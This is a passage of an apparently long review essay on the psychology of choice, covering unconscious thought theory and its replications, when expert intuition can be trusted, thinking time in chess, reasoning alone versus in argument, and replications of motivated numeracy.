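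Some of these conditions fit the theory, which predicts a larger advantage for distraction when choices are more complex. The theory gives much less reason to expect word searches to work better than anagrams, particularly since the original car experiment used anagrams. When researchers compare many small differences between studies, some will appear important by chance. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn tested the conditions with a new experiment that met all of them. They found no significant advantage for distraction in that experiment or in three follow-ups, but their largest sample was 48 people.

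Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, repeated that first experiment with 399 psychology students. Each student chose one car and one flat, making one choice after thinking and the other after three minutes of word searches, in random order. The students chose the best option 58.2 percent of the time after thinking and 61.9 percent after distraction, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.30). For each student's first choice alone, which is closer to the original design, the figures were 55.6 percent after thinking and 55.2 percent after distraction.

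The first-choice comparison has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so it rules out anything like the original gap of 35 points, but a benefit of five points is still possible. Nieuwenstein and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. The hypothesis of no effect predicted the data about eight times better than the hypothesis of an effect as large as six earlier supportive experiments suggested. In those six, 62 percent of distracted participants had chosen the best option, compared with 31 percent of deliberators. A much smaller effect would have predicted the data better than this large one did.

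They then pooled 61 published effects, including their own, and found an average advantage for distraction of 0.15 standard deviations (interval 0.03 to 0.26). But the significant results in favour of distraction came from small studies. Estimates from small studies should fall on either side of the true effect about equally often, and too few of these fell on the side closer to favouring deliberation. A standard correction added estimates for the ten studies that seemed to be missing, which reduced the average advantage to 0.02 (interval −0.10 to 0.14). This corrected figure is consistent with the result of the large experiment, but it is weaker evidence because nobody knows whether those ten studies exist.

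The MIT Press Reader calls the large experiment the final nail in the theory's coffin. That seems fair for distraction by a few minutes of puzzles, but Dijksterhuis and colleagues explained unconscious thought with a holiday example in which the problem is set aside for 48 hours. The theory's reputation has held up better than the evidence for it. *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (Replication Index, 2022) shows that publications on the subject fell slowly after 2011 while citations of them kept rising.

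### Weights, memory and first impressions

The psychologists Newell and Shanks, in a book excerpted in The MIT Press Reader, object that experimenters let cupholders count as much as fuel economy. Suppose Omar cares most about safety, fuel economy and price, so he gives each a weight of 5 and the other nine attributes a weight of 1. The Kaiwa is good on everything except those three, so it scores 9. The Hatsdun is good on those three and three others, so it scores 18. Omar sensibly picks the Hatsdun, but the experimenter marks him wrong because the Kaiwa is good on more attributes.

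Dijksterhuis had tried to limit this problem by leaving out extreme attributes and, for the roommates, using only ones that students considered at least moderately important. Random assignment also gives each group about as many people like Omar. The objection therefore explains a gap between the groups only if thinking makes people follow their own priorities more closely, in which case a low score could be a sign of good thinking. But that doesn't seem to have happened. Most people followed their own importance ratings, and according to The MIT Press Reader they did so whether they had thought, been distracted or chosen immediately. Newell and colleagues (2009) also gave one flat the most good attributes and another the more important ones. The second was the most popular choice in every group, so distracted people could take importance into account, but they weren't especially good at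 it.

Newell and Shanks also point out that deliberators, who saw dozens of facts for a few seconds each, had to work from memory. Franklin's written columns avoid this difficulty. The theory seems to be right that people can't consciously keep track of 48 facts, but someone buying a car can make a list. In Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions*, deliberators given a memory aid made better decisions than those without one.

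A different explanation is that most participants had made up their minds before the thinking or the puzzles began, because the experimenters had told them to form an impression of each car as they read. Lassiter, Lindberg and colleagues (2009), in *The Deliberation-Without-Attention Effect*, argued that the advantage of distraction is an artifact of this procedure, and Nieuwenstein and colleagues develop the same explanation for their own null result. Distracted participants may recall their earlier verdict, while deliberators look for facts that confirm it. In the large experiment, students who could think for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average, and those who took longer were no more accurate. Strick and colleagues found no advantage for distraction when people read the facts for some purpose other than judging the options. Defenders can reply that the unconscious needs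 a goal to work towards, but the finding also fits the early-verdict explanation, because people who aren't judging the options as they read have no verdict to recall.

Early impressions can explain why the two groups so often do equally well, but not why the original deliberators did no better than chance. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn examined experiments in which distraction won, and deliberators did no better than chance in all but one of them. The apparent benefit of distraction may therefore have come from deliberators doing unusually badly, either by bad luck in a small group or because several minutes of compulsory thinking spoiled a good impression. Payne and colleagues (2008) found some support for the second explanation. People who chose among lotteries after thinking for as long as they wished did better than people who had to think for a fixed time. But in the large experiment this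 made almost no difference, with 59 percent choosing the best option after a fixed three minutes and 57 percent when they set their own pace.

### Shoppers who thought longer about their furniture

The psychologist David Shanks objected that people don't normally make decisions as they did in the laboratory task. The Amsterdam group agreed and said this was why they had also studied real purchases, in a response reproduced by Bownds (2006).

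In one of these studies, Dijksterhuis and colleagues questioned 27 shoppers leaving IKEA, where people mostly buy complex products such as furniture, and 27 leaving a department store that sells simpler things. A few weeks later they telephoned the shoppers to ask how satisfied they were. More thought about a purchase went with lower satisfaction among the IKEA shoppers and higher satisfaction among the department store shoppers. A survey of 49 students about recent purchases found a similar pattern, with thought and satisfaction correlating at −0.56 for complex products and 0.57 for simple ones.

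The shoppers' satisfaction is a better measure of a good choice than a count of features such as cupholders, but nobody randomly assigned the shoppers to think more or less, and those who thought longest about a sofa may have been harder to please. The "unconscious thinkers" were the shoppers who reported less thought, and Dijksterhuis and colleagues concede that asking people can't establish whether they were thinking unconsciously. The shopper studies are weak evidence that thinking lowers satisfaction and even weaker evidence that the unconscious chooses well.

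The case against the theory is still incomplete on how satisfied people are with their choices, though. Nieuwenstein and colleagues found eight experiments that measured satisfaction one to five weeks after a choice, but excluded them from their meta-analysis because the task was different. Their null result concerns whether people pick the option with the most good attributes, and people may care about something else once they live with a choice.

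### Whether thinking improves on an immediate choice

People often mistake evidence that distraction doesn't help for evidence that deliberation does. The large experiment can't show that deliberation helps, because it had no group that chose immediately. Smaller experiments with such a group suggest that thinking from memory often helps little. In the 2004 experiments, thinking left the rating gap for flats almost unchanged and widened the gap for roommates by too little to be statistically significant. Thorsteinson and Withrow found that 153 students rated flats much the same whether they rated them immediately, after thinking, after distraction or after writing down reasons. Small studies can easily miss a modest benefit, so the conclusion that deliberation helps little is less secure than the finding that distraction has no large advantage.

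Thorsteinson and Withrow's result also bears on the poster and jam experiments. Their students spent four minutes listing what they liked and disliked about each flat, expecting that nobody would collect the lists, and this did not make their judgments worse. The flats were described only through written facts, so the result fits the idea that explaining a preference does little harm when the reasons are easy to put into words. The same idea suggests that listing reasons would do more harm if students had walked through the rooms.

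Deliberation may help more when a person has relevant knowledge. Mamede and colleagues (2010) gave complex cases to physicians and medical students. The physicians made better diagnoses after deliberating than after distraction, while the students did equally well either way. However, De Vries and colleagues (2010) found that distraction led to better diagnoses of complex cases, so the evidence from medicine is mixed.

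## When experts should trust their intuition

Fire commanders often have to act before they can list all their options. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how they decide. The researchers expected each commander to save time by comparing only two options, but the commanders usually came up with just one, according to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

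Klein calls his explanation the recognition-primed decision model. Some cue, such as the colour of the smoke, reminds the commander of a pattern he has learned over ten years or more of real and imagined fires. The pattern suggests an action, and he imagines carrying it out in this building. If it seems to work, he gives the order. If he sees a flaw, he tries to fix it, and he moves on to the next most plausible action only if he can't. The psychologist Herbert Simon said of the first step, "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." On this view, a commander who senses that a house is about to collapse is doing much the same thing as a child who recognizes a dog but can't say how.

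So commanders do deliberate, but about whether one action would work. Unlike the students in the jam and poster studies, they don't have to explain why they like it. The research also provides clearer evidence of how commanders decide than of how well they decide. No experiment had half of them compare options and then measured whether fires did more damage. Researchers in this tradition usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues, who might remark that a fire would have spread less if a certain captain had been there.

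Evidence from neonatal intensive care nurses supports the model more strongly, because blood tests can later confirm or refute their hunches. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) studied nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first explain how they knew, but by going through specific cases with them, the researchers identified the signs they had been using. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. If someone had asked the nurses to write down their reasons, they might have listed the adult signs and begun to doubt a correct hunch. This is speculation, but Wilson and colleagues' account of reasons analysis would predict it.

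### Formulas that match or beat experts

Other psychologists had good reason to be less impressed by experts. In 1954 the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how accurately experts and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success and violent behaviour. The formulas used only some of the information the experts had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study.

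Grove and colleagues (2000) later pooled 136 comparisons of this kind, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, the experts did better in eight, and there was no difference in 65. Using a formula therefore rarely reduced accuracy, but in about half of the comparisons it didn't improve it either. The advantage may be smaller still for diagnosing disease. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded, from a limited number of studies, that such rules are rarely better than doctors' judgment.

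An experiment by Goldberg (1970) helps explain why the formulas do so well. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, then applied those weights to new patients, whom the clinicians also judged. The formula built from a clinician's judgments was almost always more accurate than the clinician.

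This seems odd, because the formula contains no knowledge that the clinician lacks. But people who see the same case twice often give two different answers, and a formula always gives the same one. In terms of the weighted-sum model, a clinician's judgment J is her usual evaluation V plus a random error e:

J = V + e

If the error is unrelated to V and to the outcome, it weakens the correlation r between her judgments and the outcome:

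r(J, outcome) = r(V, outcome) × SD(V) / SD(J)

SD is the standard deviation. Suppose that her usual weights would give a correlation of 0.40 with the outcome, and that her errors have the same SD as V. SD(J) is then about 1.41 times SD(V), and her actual correlation drops to 0.28, compared with 0.40 for the formula.

Goldberg's clinicians lost accuracy because their judgments were inconsistent, which is a different problem from the shift in weights that Wilson and colleagues propose for reasons analysis. More careful thinking could reduce the inconsistency if it made people apply the same weights every time, but a clinician who thinks hard and finds a new consideration in every case might become even less consistent.

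### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Daniel Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he got to know each candidate and could tell how well the man would do. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt the same insight when he assessed candidates. He named this feeling the illusion of validity. Half a century later, he and Klein worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and were surprised to agree about most things.

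They concluded that skilled intuition depends on two conditions. First, the environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning things a person can notice that are reliably related to what will happen or to what an action will achieve. Second, the person needs enough practice to learn those cues, with quick and clear feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where a good player loses many hands but makes money over time. According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists but develops only under certain conditions.

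People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful, from wicked ones, where it is missing or misleading. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease himself, and his hunches seemed correct when the patients fell ill. A manager who hires by instinct faces a milder version of the same problem, since she never learns how the applicants she rejected would have done.

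Chess meets both conditions because its rules never change and a serious player finds out thousands of times whether her ideas work. Chase and Simon estimated in 1973 that a chess master can recognize between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns. Neonatal nursing also meets the conditions, because an infected baby shows early signs and the nurse soon learns whether she was right.

Picking stocks doesn't meet the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, investors would already have bought it and pushed up the price. Long-range political forecasting doesn't seem to meet it either. Tetlock (2005) found that highly educated experts were no better at it than untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible, arguing that nobody could have forecast the twentieth century when the fertilized eggs that became Hitler,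 Stalin and Mao might have been female. Their conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, which shows only that expertise didn't help. But if the cues are missing, careful analysis won't supply them either. An investor who spends a week studying company reports instead of following her hunches may well do just as badly.

These conditions apply to tasks more than to professions. In 1992 Shanteau listed skilled and unskilled professions, and nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists. An auditor may judge unpaid invoices well but signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein think this mixture is normal and encourages overconfidence. For example, a financial analyst who is good at predicting a company's sales can easily assume she also knows whether its shares are cheap.

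Experts can't rely on their confidence to tell which of their intuitions to trust. Confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, so several weak pieces of evidence that agree can produce a strong conviction. Confident intuitions are sometimes wrong even when checking them would take only a few seconds. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half of the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT gave the wrong answer, as did around 90 percent at some less selective ones.

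Kahneman and Klein suggest judging an intuition by the environment and the person's history of learning about that environment. They also recommend a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. In this kind of deliberation, people look for flaws in a plan, much as a fire commander does in his head.

The original dispute was also partly about standards. Klein's colleagues compared professionals with the best people in their field, while Meehl's followers compared them with the best available formula. An experienced clinician can easily outperform a beginner but do worse than the formula, so both groups could be right about her.

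### Basketball shots, handbags and handball

Kahneman and Klein's conditions predict which intuitions will be good, but an expert also needs to know whether analysis would be better. Dane, Rockmann and Pratt (2012), in *When should I trust my gut?*, compared the two in laboratory experiments with people whose knowledge of the subject varied. In one experiment, participants judged basketball shots. In the other, they tried to tell genuine designer handbags from fakes. In both, intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the subject well.

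This fits the earlier finding that keen basketball fans picked fewer winners after analyzing their reasons. But it doesn't by itself show that knowledgeable people should avoid analysis, because intuition can improve relative to analysis and still do no better. Dane and colleagues also chose tasks that are hard to break into smaller parts. In an account from Boston College, Pratt recommends trusting intuition only for broad evaluations in an area a person knows in depth, so the advice doesn't apply to tasks like checking a tax return.

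Experts often have to think of the options themselves, and the order in which options occur to them may matter. In Johnson and Raab's handball experiment (2003), players came up with possible actions and then chose among them. Their first ideas tended to be better than later ones. Johnson and Raab proposed that experienced players do well to "take the first", since each further idea is likely to be worse and gives them another chance to reject a good one.

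Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, tested how much expertise reliable intuition takes. They repeated an earlier study in which 34 chess players, some of them grandmasters, thought of about three moves per position, and the moves got worse from the first to the third. The new study had 92 players of lower average strength, who named an intuitive move, listed other candidates and then picked the one they thought best. This time the first move had no clear advantage over the later ones. But the players' intuitive moves were no worse than the ones they chose after thinking, so thinking hadn't helped them much. The study used only four positions, which is very few for a general conclusion about chess.

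In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts’ superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) gave players chess problems with a clear best move and five minutes to solve each one. Players thought aloud, so the researchers could use a computer to score both the first move each player mentioned and the final choice. After deliberating, experts and weaker players alike chose better moves than the ones they had first mentioned, on both easy and hard problems.

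Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, report that in easy positions the stronger players kept their first move 73 percent of the time, and the weaker players 50 percent. In hard positions the figures were 22 and 25 percent. So experts had better first ideas in positions they found easy, but still changed their minds about most of the hard ones. Players may also look at the board for several seconds before mentioning a first move, in which case the experiment probably understates how much thinking adds to an immediate reaction.

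The two chess studies may differ because of the problems they used. One of Raab and colleagues' positions had six good moves, which left little room to improve on a decent first idea. Moxley and colleagues used tactical problems, where a player who calculates a few moves ahead can discover that an attractive move loses a piece, a kind of check that people choosing among posters don't have.

### How long chess professionals think

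*Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026) used chess clock data to study thinking time across more than 215,000 moves from professional games. It left out each player's first 15 moves, which players often make from memory, and used a chess program far stronger than any human to identify the best move in each position. In games where each player had at least two hours, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a drop of 2.3 percentage points in the chance of playing the best one. The study compared moves by the same player in the same game, so the result can't be due to weaker players being slower.

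The professionals' fast moves could be better than their slow ones even if thinking helped them, because players choose how long to think, and they think longer when they are unsure. LMU's *Complex decisions* (2026), a press release from Sunde's university in Munich, nevertheless has the subtitle "The faster the better". Suppose Lena recognizes some positions at once, and in those she plays the best move 80 percent of the time. In unfamiliar positions, she would find it 30 percent of the time if she moved at once and 50 percent after ten minutes. If she thinks only about the unfamiliar ones, she will find the best move in 80 percent of her fast moves and 50 percent of her slow ones, even though thinking improved her chances each time.

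Sunde and colleagues tried to account for this by controlling for how hard each position was for the computer, but the fall per minute shrank only to 1.8 points. A position that is easy for a computer can still be hard for a person, though, and the researchers themselves suggest that players think longer when a position feels difficult. There is also a hint in their data that time is useful. Among moves that took equally long, players with more time left on the clock did slightly better, by about 0.8 points for every extra ten minutes.

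Vidulich and Tsang come closer to testing the effect of thinking time, because tournament rules set the time limits in their data. They compared how 20 grandmasters played against the same opponents in slow games, which allowed an average of three minutes per move, and in fast games, which allowed 7.5 seconds. They measured how much worse each move was than the computer's choice, in units worth roughly one pawn. The average loss was 0.20 in slow games and 0.38 in fast ones, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in the fast games. Some of them may have cared less about the fast tournament, which supplemented the main event. Still, the average loss nearly doubled, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the best players barely need to deliberate.

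Earlier evidence for that idea was weaker than it looked. When Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played several strong opponents at once, his performance rating dropped from 2750 to 2646. Gobet and Simon took such a small drop as a sign that he relied mainly on recognition. Critics replied that 2646 would have put him around 60th in the world. Burns found that results in five-minute games accounted for 64 to 81 percent of the differences in players' ranking at slower chess, so quick recognition probably contributes a lot to differences in skill. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, likewise found that stronger players were better at evaluating positions they had seen only briefly. But these findings don't show that deliberation is unnecessary, since a player with superb intuition can still gain from checking it.

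### Whether people are experts on their own tastes

Someone eating jam easily meets both conditions. The taste of one spoonful is an excellent guide to whether she will enjoy the next, and she has had immediate feedback at thousands of breakfasts. One criticism of the jam study, published in the MIT Press Reader, is that it doesn't explain where the students' first reactions came from. Recognition is a reasonable explanation, since the students may have learned over the years what they like without learning to describe it. This would explain why their ratings agreed with the trained tasters' only if most people like roughly the same jams, which may well be true.

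The same idea may resolve an apparent conflict. In the handbag and basketball experiments, intuition looked relatively better for people with more knowledge. In the poster experiment, knowledge seemed to protect people from the harm of analyzing reasons, so novices were the ones who should have trusted their first reactions. The difference may be that a novice judging handbags has no good intuition to rely on, while a student who has never taken an art course still has long experience of what she enjoys looking at, which gives her some expertise in her own taste. No one has tested this explanation directly, and the evidence that art knowledge mattered is weak.

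Intuition is less reliable when people need to predict a reaction they haven't had yet or have never had the chance to check. The MIT Press Reader describes, for example, how the psychologist John Gottman and his colleagues learned to predict which marriages would last by carefully inspecting videos of couples talking. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell, who had celebrated snap judgments in his book *Blink*, tried the same videos and did no better than chance. He had surely watched many couples talk, but he had no record of which conversations came before a divorce.

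Most people choose a career, spouse or country only a few times, and each choice takes years to turn out well or badly. They never learn how the alternatives would have turned out. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, a strong feeling about such a choice deserves less trust than a strong feeling about jam. Deliberation has the same problem, because people also get little practice and feedback in reasoning about these choices. A formula can't replace judgment here because there is no agreed measure of success and no large set of similar cases. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Trust Your Head or Your Gut?* reports that people switch between gut feeling and reasoning depending on the kind of choice and how much they know about it. That seems sensible, but the finding doesn't show how well this works out for them.

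A big choice usually involves some smaller judgments that a person has practised and others that she hasn't. Darwin's lists of reasons for and against marrying included both. Emma Wedgwood was his cousin, so he had years of evidence about whether he enjoyed her company, and he could probably trust his feelings about that. He had no experience of how children would disrupt his work, so he would have done better to ask a few scientists who were fathers.

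## Reasoning alone and reasoning with others

Darwin wrote his lists by himself, as do most people who follow Franklin's advice. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber argue that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade one another and to avoid falling for bad arguments. If so, a person who reasons alone will mostly find support for what she already believes, and she will reason much better with someone who disagrees.

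The claim about disagreement has held up well for problems with a provable answer, but the evidence on reasoning alone is more mixed. The most famous finding used to support that second claim has mostly failed to replicate.

### Why reasoning might have evolved for argument

Mercier and Sperber define reasoning narrowly, as reaching a conclusion while being aware of an argument for it. People reach most conclusions without knowing how, as when someone sees from a friend's face that he is upset. Even when a person reasons, her sense that the argument is good is an intuition. For example, "I think, therefore I am" immediately strikes most people as convincing, although philosophers still disagree about why it works.

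According to the theory, people gain a great deal from what others tell them, but a speaker may be mistaken or lying. If listeners usually lost out by listening, they would stop, and speakers would gain nothing by talking. So listeners have to be careful. They consider how competent and well-meaning the speaker is and check whether her claim fits what they already believe.

Careful listeners reject some claims that are true and useful, and arguments help with this problem. Suppose Ruth tells Tom that the bridge upstream has collapsed, and he doesn't trust her. She points out that nobody has arrived from the far side since the storm. Tom already knew that and can see it supports her claim, so he no longer has to take her word for it. Both of them benefit, which is why Mercier and Sperber think natural selection favoured the ability to produce and evaluate arguments. They accept that reasoning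 has other uses but think it is better suited to argument, just as human feet can run but are better shaped for walking.

The theory predicts that people will treat their own arguments differently from other people's. Someone who wants to persuade a listener has little use for arguments against her own view, so she should look for arguments in its favour. She can also begin with a weak one, because the listener will soon tell her what is wrong with it. The listener should judge her arguments more critically than she does, because he might end up believing something false.

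These habits work well together in conversation. When someone reasons alone, nobody objects to her weak arguments, so she collects more of them and becomes more confident. Mercier and Sperber also predict that she will drift towards whichever option is easiest to justify, even if it isn't the best. The students who explained their likes and then took home a cat poster fit this prediction, but they fit Wilson and colleagues' explanation equally well.

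The evolutionary part of the theory is hard to test. Mercier and Sperber admit that there is hardly any archaeological evidence about ancient arguments, so they rely on how people reason now. But people might produce one-sided arguments because the considerations that come to mind most easily are often the ones that led them to their opinion. And even if reasoning did evolve for argument, people may have learned to use it well for private decisions, just as they have learned to use their hands for typing. Still, someone deciding whether to think a problem through alone needs to know only whether the theory's predictions are right, not how reasoning evolved.

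### Rejecting one's own arguments

In early studies that Mercier and Sperber review, the psychologists David Perkins and Deanna Kuhn asked people to think for a few minutes about a question, such as why children fail at school, and then defend their answer. Most participants did not anticipate objections. But people can find objections to someone else's view. When Kuhn and colleagues asked mock jurors for a verdict and then presented a different one, nearly all of them could argue against the alternative.

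Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues tested this difference more directly in *The selective laziness of reasoning* (2016). Participants answered short logic problems, such as what follows about a shop's fruit if none of its apples are organic, and wrote an argument for each answer. Most kept their first answer while writing their argument. They then read other people's answers and arguments and decided whether to accept them. For one problem, the researchers presented each participant's own earlier argument as a stranger's.

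Some participants noticed that the argument presented as a stranger's was their own. Among those who didn't, 56 percent rejected it in the first experiment and 58 percent in the second. They rejected wrong arguments more often than right ones, so they weren't just being hostile to a stranger. They could tell good arguments from bad ones but had used this ability much less on their own work.

The figures probably overstate how often people would reject their own arguments, because they exclude participants who recognized theirs. Participants who had thought carefully about a problem were presumably more likely both to remember their argument and to have written a good one. Still, many people accepted arguments of their own that they would have rejected from someone else, as Mercier and Sperber predicted.

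### Attitudes that grow stronger with thought

Thinking about something by oneself can strengthen an attitude toward it, even when nobody asks for arguments. In the 1970s the social psychologist Abraham Tesser studied what happens when people think about something for a few minutes. In his experiment with Sadler (1973), participants heard a recording of a partner who came across as likeable or unpleasant. Some then thought about the partner, while others did a distracting task. Although they had learned nothing new about him, those who thought about a likeable partner ended up liking him more than the distracted participants did, and those who thought about an unpleasant one disliked him more.

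Suppose Keiko thinks about a new colleague, and four out of every five of her thoughts are favourable. After five thoughts, she has four favourable and one unfavourable, a balance of +3. After 20, she has 16 favourable and four unfavourable, a balance of +12. Her opinion is now four times as strong if it depends on the balance, but unchanged if it depends on the proportion of favourable thoughts. Tesser's results suggest either that people add up their thoughts to some extent or that their later thoughts are more one-sided than their earlier ones, as Mercier and Sperber would expect.

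This seems to conflict with the course study, in which students distinguished less between the courses after rating every piece of information. But those students had to consider everything on a list, good or bad, while Tesser's participants could think about whatever they liked. What people already know also seems to matter. Tesser and Leone (1977) found that thinking made attitudes more extreme when people had well-organized beliefs about the subject. This fits Wilson and colleagues' explanation of why knowing about art seemed to protect students' preferences, and suggests that thinking may even strengthen such preferences.

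Keiko has become more certain about her colleague without any new evidence, and if her first impression was wrong, it will be harder to correct. Her stronger attitude isn't necessarily worse, since her colleague may be as good as she now thinks.

In 2013 Fernbach and colleagues reported an apparent remedy, which was to ask people to explain step by step how a political policy, such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, would produce its effects. People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it this way. Afterwards, participants said they understood the policies less well than they had thought, and they took more moderate positions on them.

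The first of these results has been replicated, but the second has not. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three preregistered replications, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. As before, explaining the policies lowered people's sense of how well they understood them, but their positions stayed just as extreme and they favoured their own political side just as much. People apparently don't need to understand a policy to feel strongly about it. In the same experiments, people who justified their positions came to hold them more strongly. This agrees with earlier experiments and strengthens the evidence that giving reasons for a view can entrench it.

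### The skin cream and the gun ban

If people reason mainly to defend their views, the best reasoners might be the most biased, because they are better at finding a defence. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea with 1,111 American adults. Participants first took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each then read about a fictional study and said what it showed.

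In one version, some patients with a rash had used a new skin cream for two weeks and others had not. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, give the numbers:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The tempting answer is that the cream works. Far more of the people who used it got better than got worse (223 against 75), and more people got better with it than without it (223 against 107). But the group that used the cream was also much larger. The correct comparison is between the proportions that got better:

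With the cream: 223 / (223 + 75) = 75%

Without the cream: 107 / (107 + 21) = 84%

Patients did worse with the cream than without it, but Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would lead participants to conclude that it helped. For some participants, they swapped the column headings, so that the cream helped but the shortcuts would lead to the conclusion that it made rashes worse.

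Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results from a study of cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The columns gave the number of cities where crime fell and the number where it rose. Again, the headings determined whether the correct answer was that cities with a ban did better or worse. Most liberals would have liked to hear that the ban reduced crime, and most conservatives that it increased crime.

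Fifty-nine percent of participants got the problem wrong. Numeracy helped a lot when the problem was about skin cream. Among people who scored in the top tenth on the numeracy test, 75 percent answered the skin cream version correctly, but only 57 percent did so when the problem was about guns.

Using a statistical model, Kahan and colleagues estimated that people with low numeracy (three correct answers out of nine) were 25 percentage points more likely to give the correct answer about guns if their politics favoured that answer than if their politics favoured the wrong one. Among people with high numeracy (seven out of nine), the gap was 45 points. Politics made no meaningful difference when the problem was about skin cream.

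The proposed explanation is that numerate people used their skill selectively. They accepted the tempting answer when it suited their politics, but looked harder at the numbers and found the right answer when it didn't. People who were bad with numbers couldn't work out the right answer even when they wanted to. Kahan and colleagues call the effect motivated numeracy, a form of motivated reasoning, in which people steer their reasoning towards a conclusion they want to reach.

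Three features of the study limit what it can prove about deliberation. First, the 20-point difference between the gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could have been as low as 4. Second, numerate people read unwelcome data no less accurately than other people did. According to the model, they did slightly better, by 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, which could easily be chance. The groups grew further apart because numerate people did much better with welcome data. Third, participants were not randomly assigned to think more or less, and numerate people differ from others in education, in what they read and probably in how closely they follow politics.

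Kahan and colleagues don't regard selective reasoning as irrational for the individual. One citizen's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime, but she might lose her friends' trust if she disagrees with them about it. So it may be in her interest to believe whatever her side believes, even though everyone suffers if all citizens do the same. This defence is more plausible for a dinner with friends than for an anonymous online survey, where nobody she knows will see her answer. She might reason the same way in the survey out of habit, but the experiment doesn't test that.

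### Replications of motivated numeracy

Ballarini and Sloman reported one of the first failures to replicate the effect in 2017. A guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017) questioned whether their study was a convincing replication, and Kahan and Peters argued that such failures might come from small samples that didn't represent ordinary Americans.

Neither complaint applies well to the later studies. Persson and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication with 3,000 participants and, according to Yu and Opfer, found that political bias did not generally grow with numeracy. For *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population, after one of the original researchers confirmed that it was representative enough. They used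 the original numbers and preregistered their analysis. Each participant saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics (95 percent confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5). But numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether the answer suited them or not. On gun control, the original issue, the political gap was 19 points among less numerate participants and only 2 among more numerate ones. This is the opposite of what motivated numeracy predicts, though it could be due to chance.

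Stagnaro and colleagues also list ten earlier attempts by other researchers to replicate the finding. One, in Australia, succeeded, six failed, and three had mixed results. One study they count as a failure is *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), in which Connor, Sullivan and colleagues tested 746 Western Europeans with data about immigration. Connor and colleagues say they reproduced the basic effect, but they did not find the predicted greater polarization among highly numerate people, and that prediction has the weakest record overall.

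The simpler finding, that people read data less accurately when they dislike the answer, has much stronger support, but it doesn't appear on every issue. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports that, in a sample of 1,114, Democrats and Republicans read data on masks, vaccines and lockdowns about equally well.

### Prior beliefs and unwelcome conclusions

Even where the bias does appear, it may come from what people already believe rather than what they want to believe. A doctor who read that aspirin triples the risk of drowning would check the figures before accepting them, and she would be right to, even if she had no feelings about aspirin. A liberal who already believes that gun bans reduce crime has a similar reason to look twice at a table suggesting that they increase it. Liberals and conservatives differ both in what they want to be true and in what they think is true,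 so comparing the two groups can't show which difference causes the bias.

One of Kahan and colleagues' results fits the explanation based on prior beliefs. Their model estimated that a person with average politics and average numeracy would be 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that the ban increased crime than when it showed that the ban decreased crime. The researchers hadn't predicted this, and they suggest that many people of all political outlooks expected the ban not to work.

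Yu and Opfer compared the explanations by asking 1,000 people in advance how they thought gun control affects crime, or how a new skin cream affects a rash. Prior beliefs produced motivated numeracy, but political outlook did not. Numeracy helped people more when the data agreed with what they already believed, and this was as true for skin cream as for guns. People's friends rarely care what they think about skin cream, so this looks like strong support for the role of prior beliefs.

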